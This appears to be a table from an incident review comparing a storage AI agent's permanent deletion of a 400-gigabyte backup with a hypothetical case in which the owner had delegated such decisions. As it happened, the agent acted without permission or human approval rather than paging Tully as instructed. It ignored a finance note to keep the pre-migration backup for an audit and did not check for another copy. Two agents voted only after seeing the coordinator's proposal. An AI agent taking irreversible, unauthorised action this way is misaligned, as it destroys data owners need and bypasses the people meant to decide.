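| Log entry | As it happened | If the owner had delegated storage decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Storage agent permanently deleted one 400-gigabyte backup at 2:14 | The same |
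| Permission | None; Friday's message lists other steps, then says to page Tully | Owner's message on Friday: agents decide what stays on the disk |
| Person who approved this deletion | Nobody | Nobody; the owner's message made this unnecessary |
| Agents consulted | Three; two voted after seeing the coordinator's proposal | The same |
| Reasons for | Payments due to stop at about five; no program had opened the file for eleven months | The same |
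| Reasons against | Finance note: keep the pre-migration backup until the audit is done | The same |
| Not checked | Whether this was that backup; whether the audit was over; whether another copy existed | The same |
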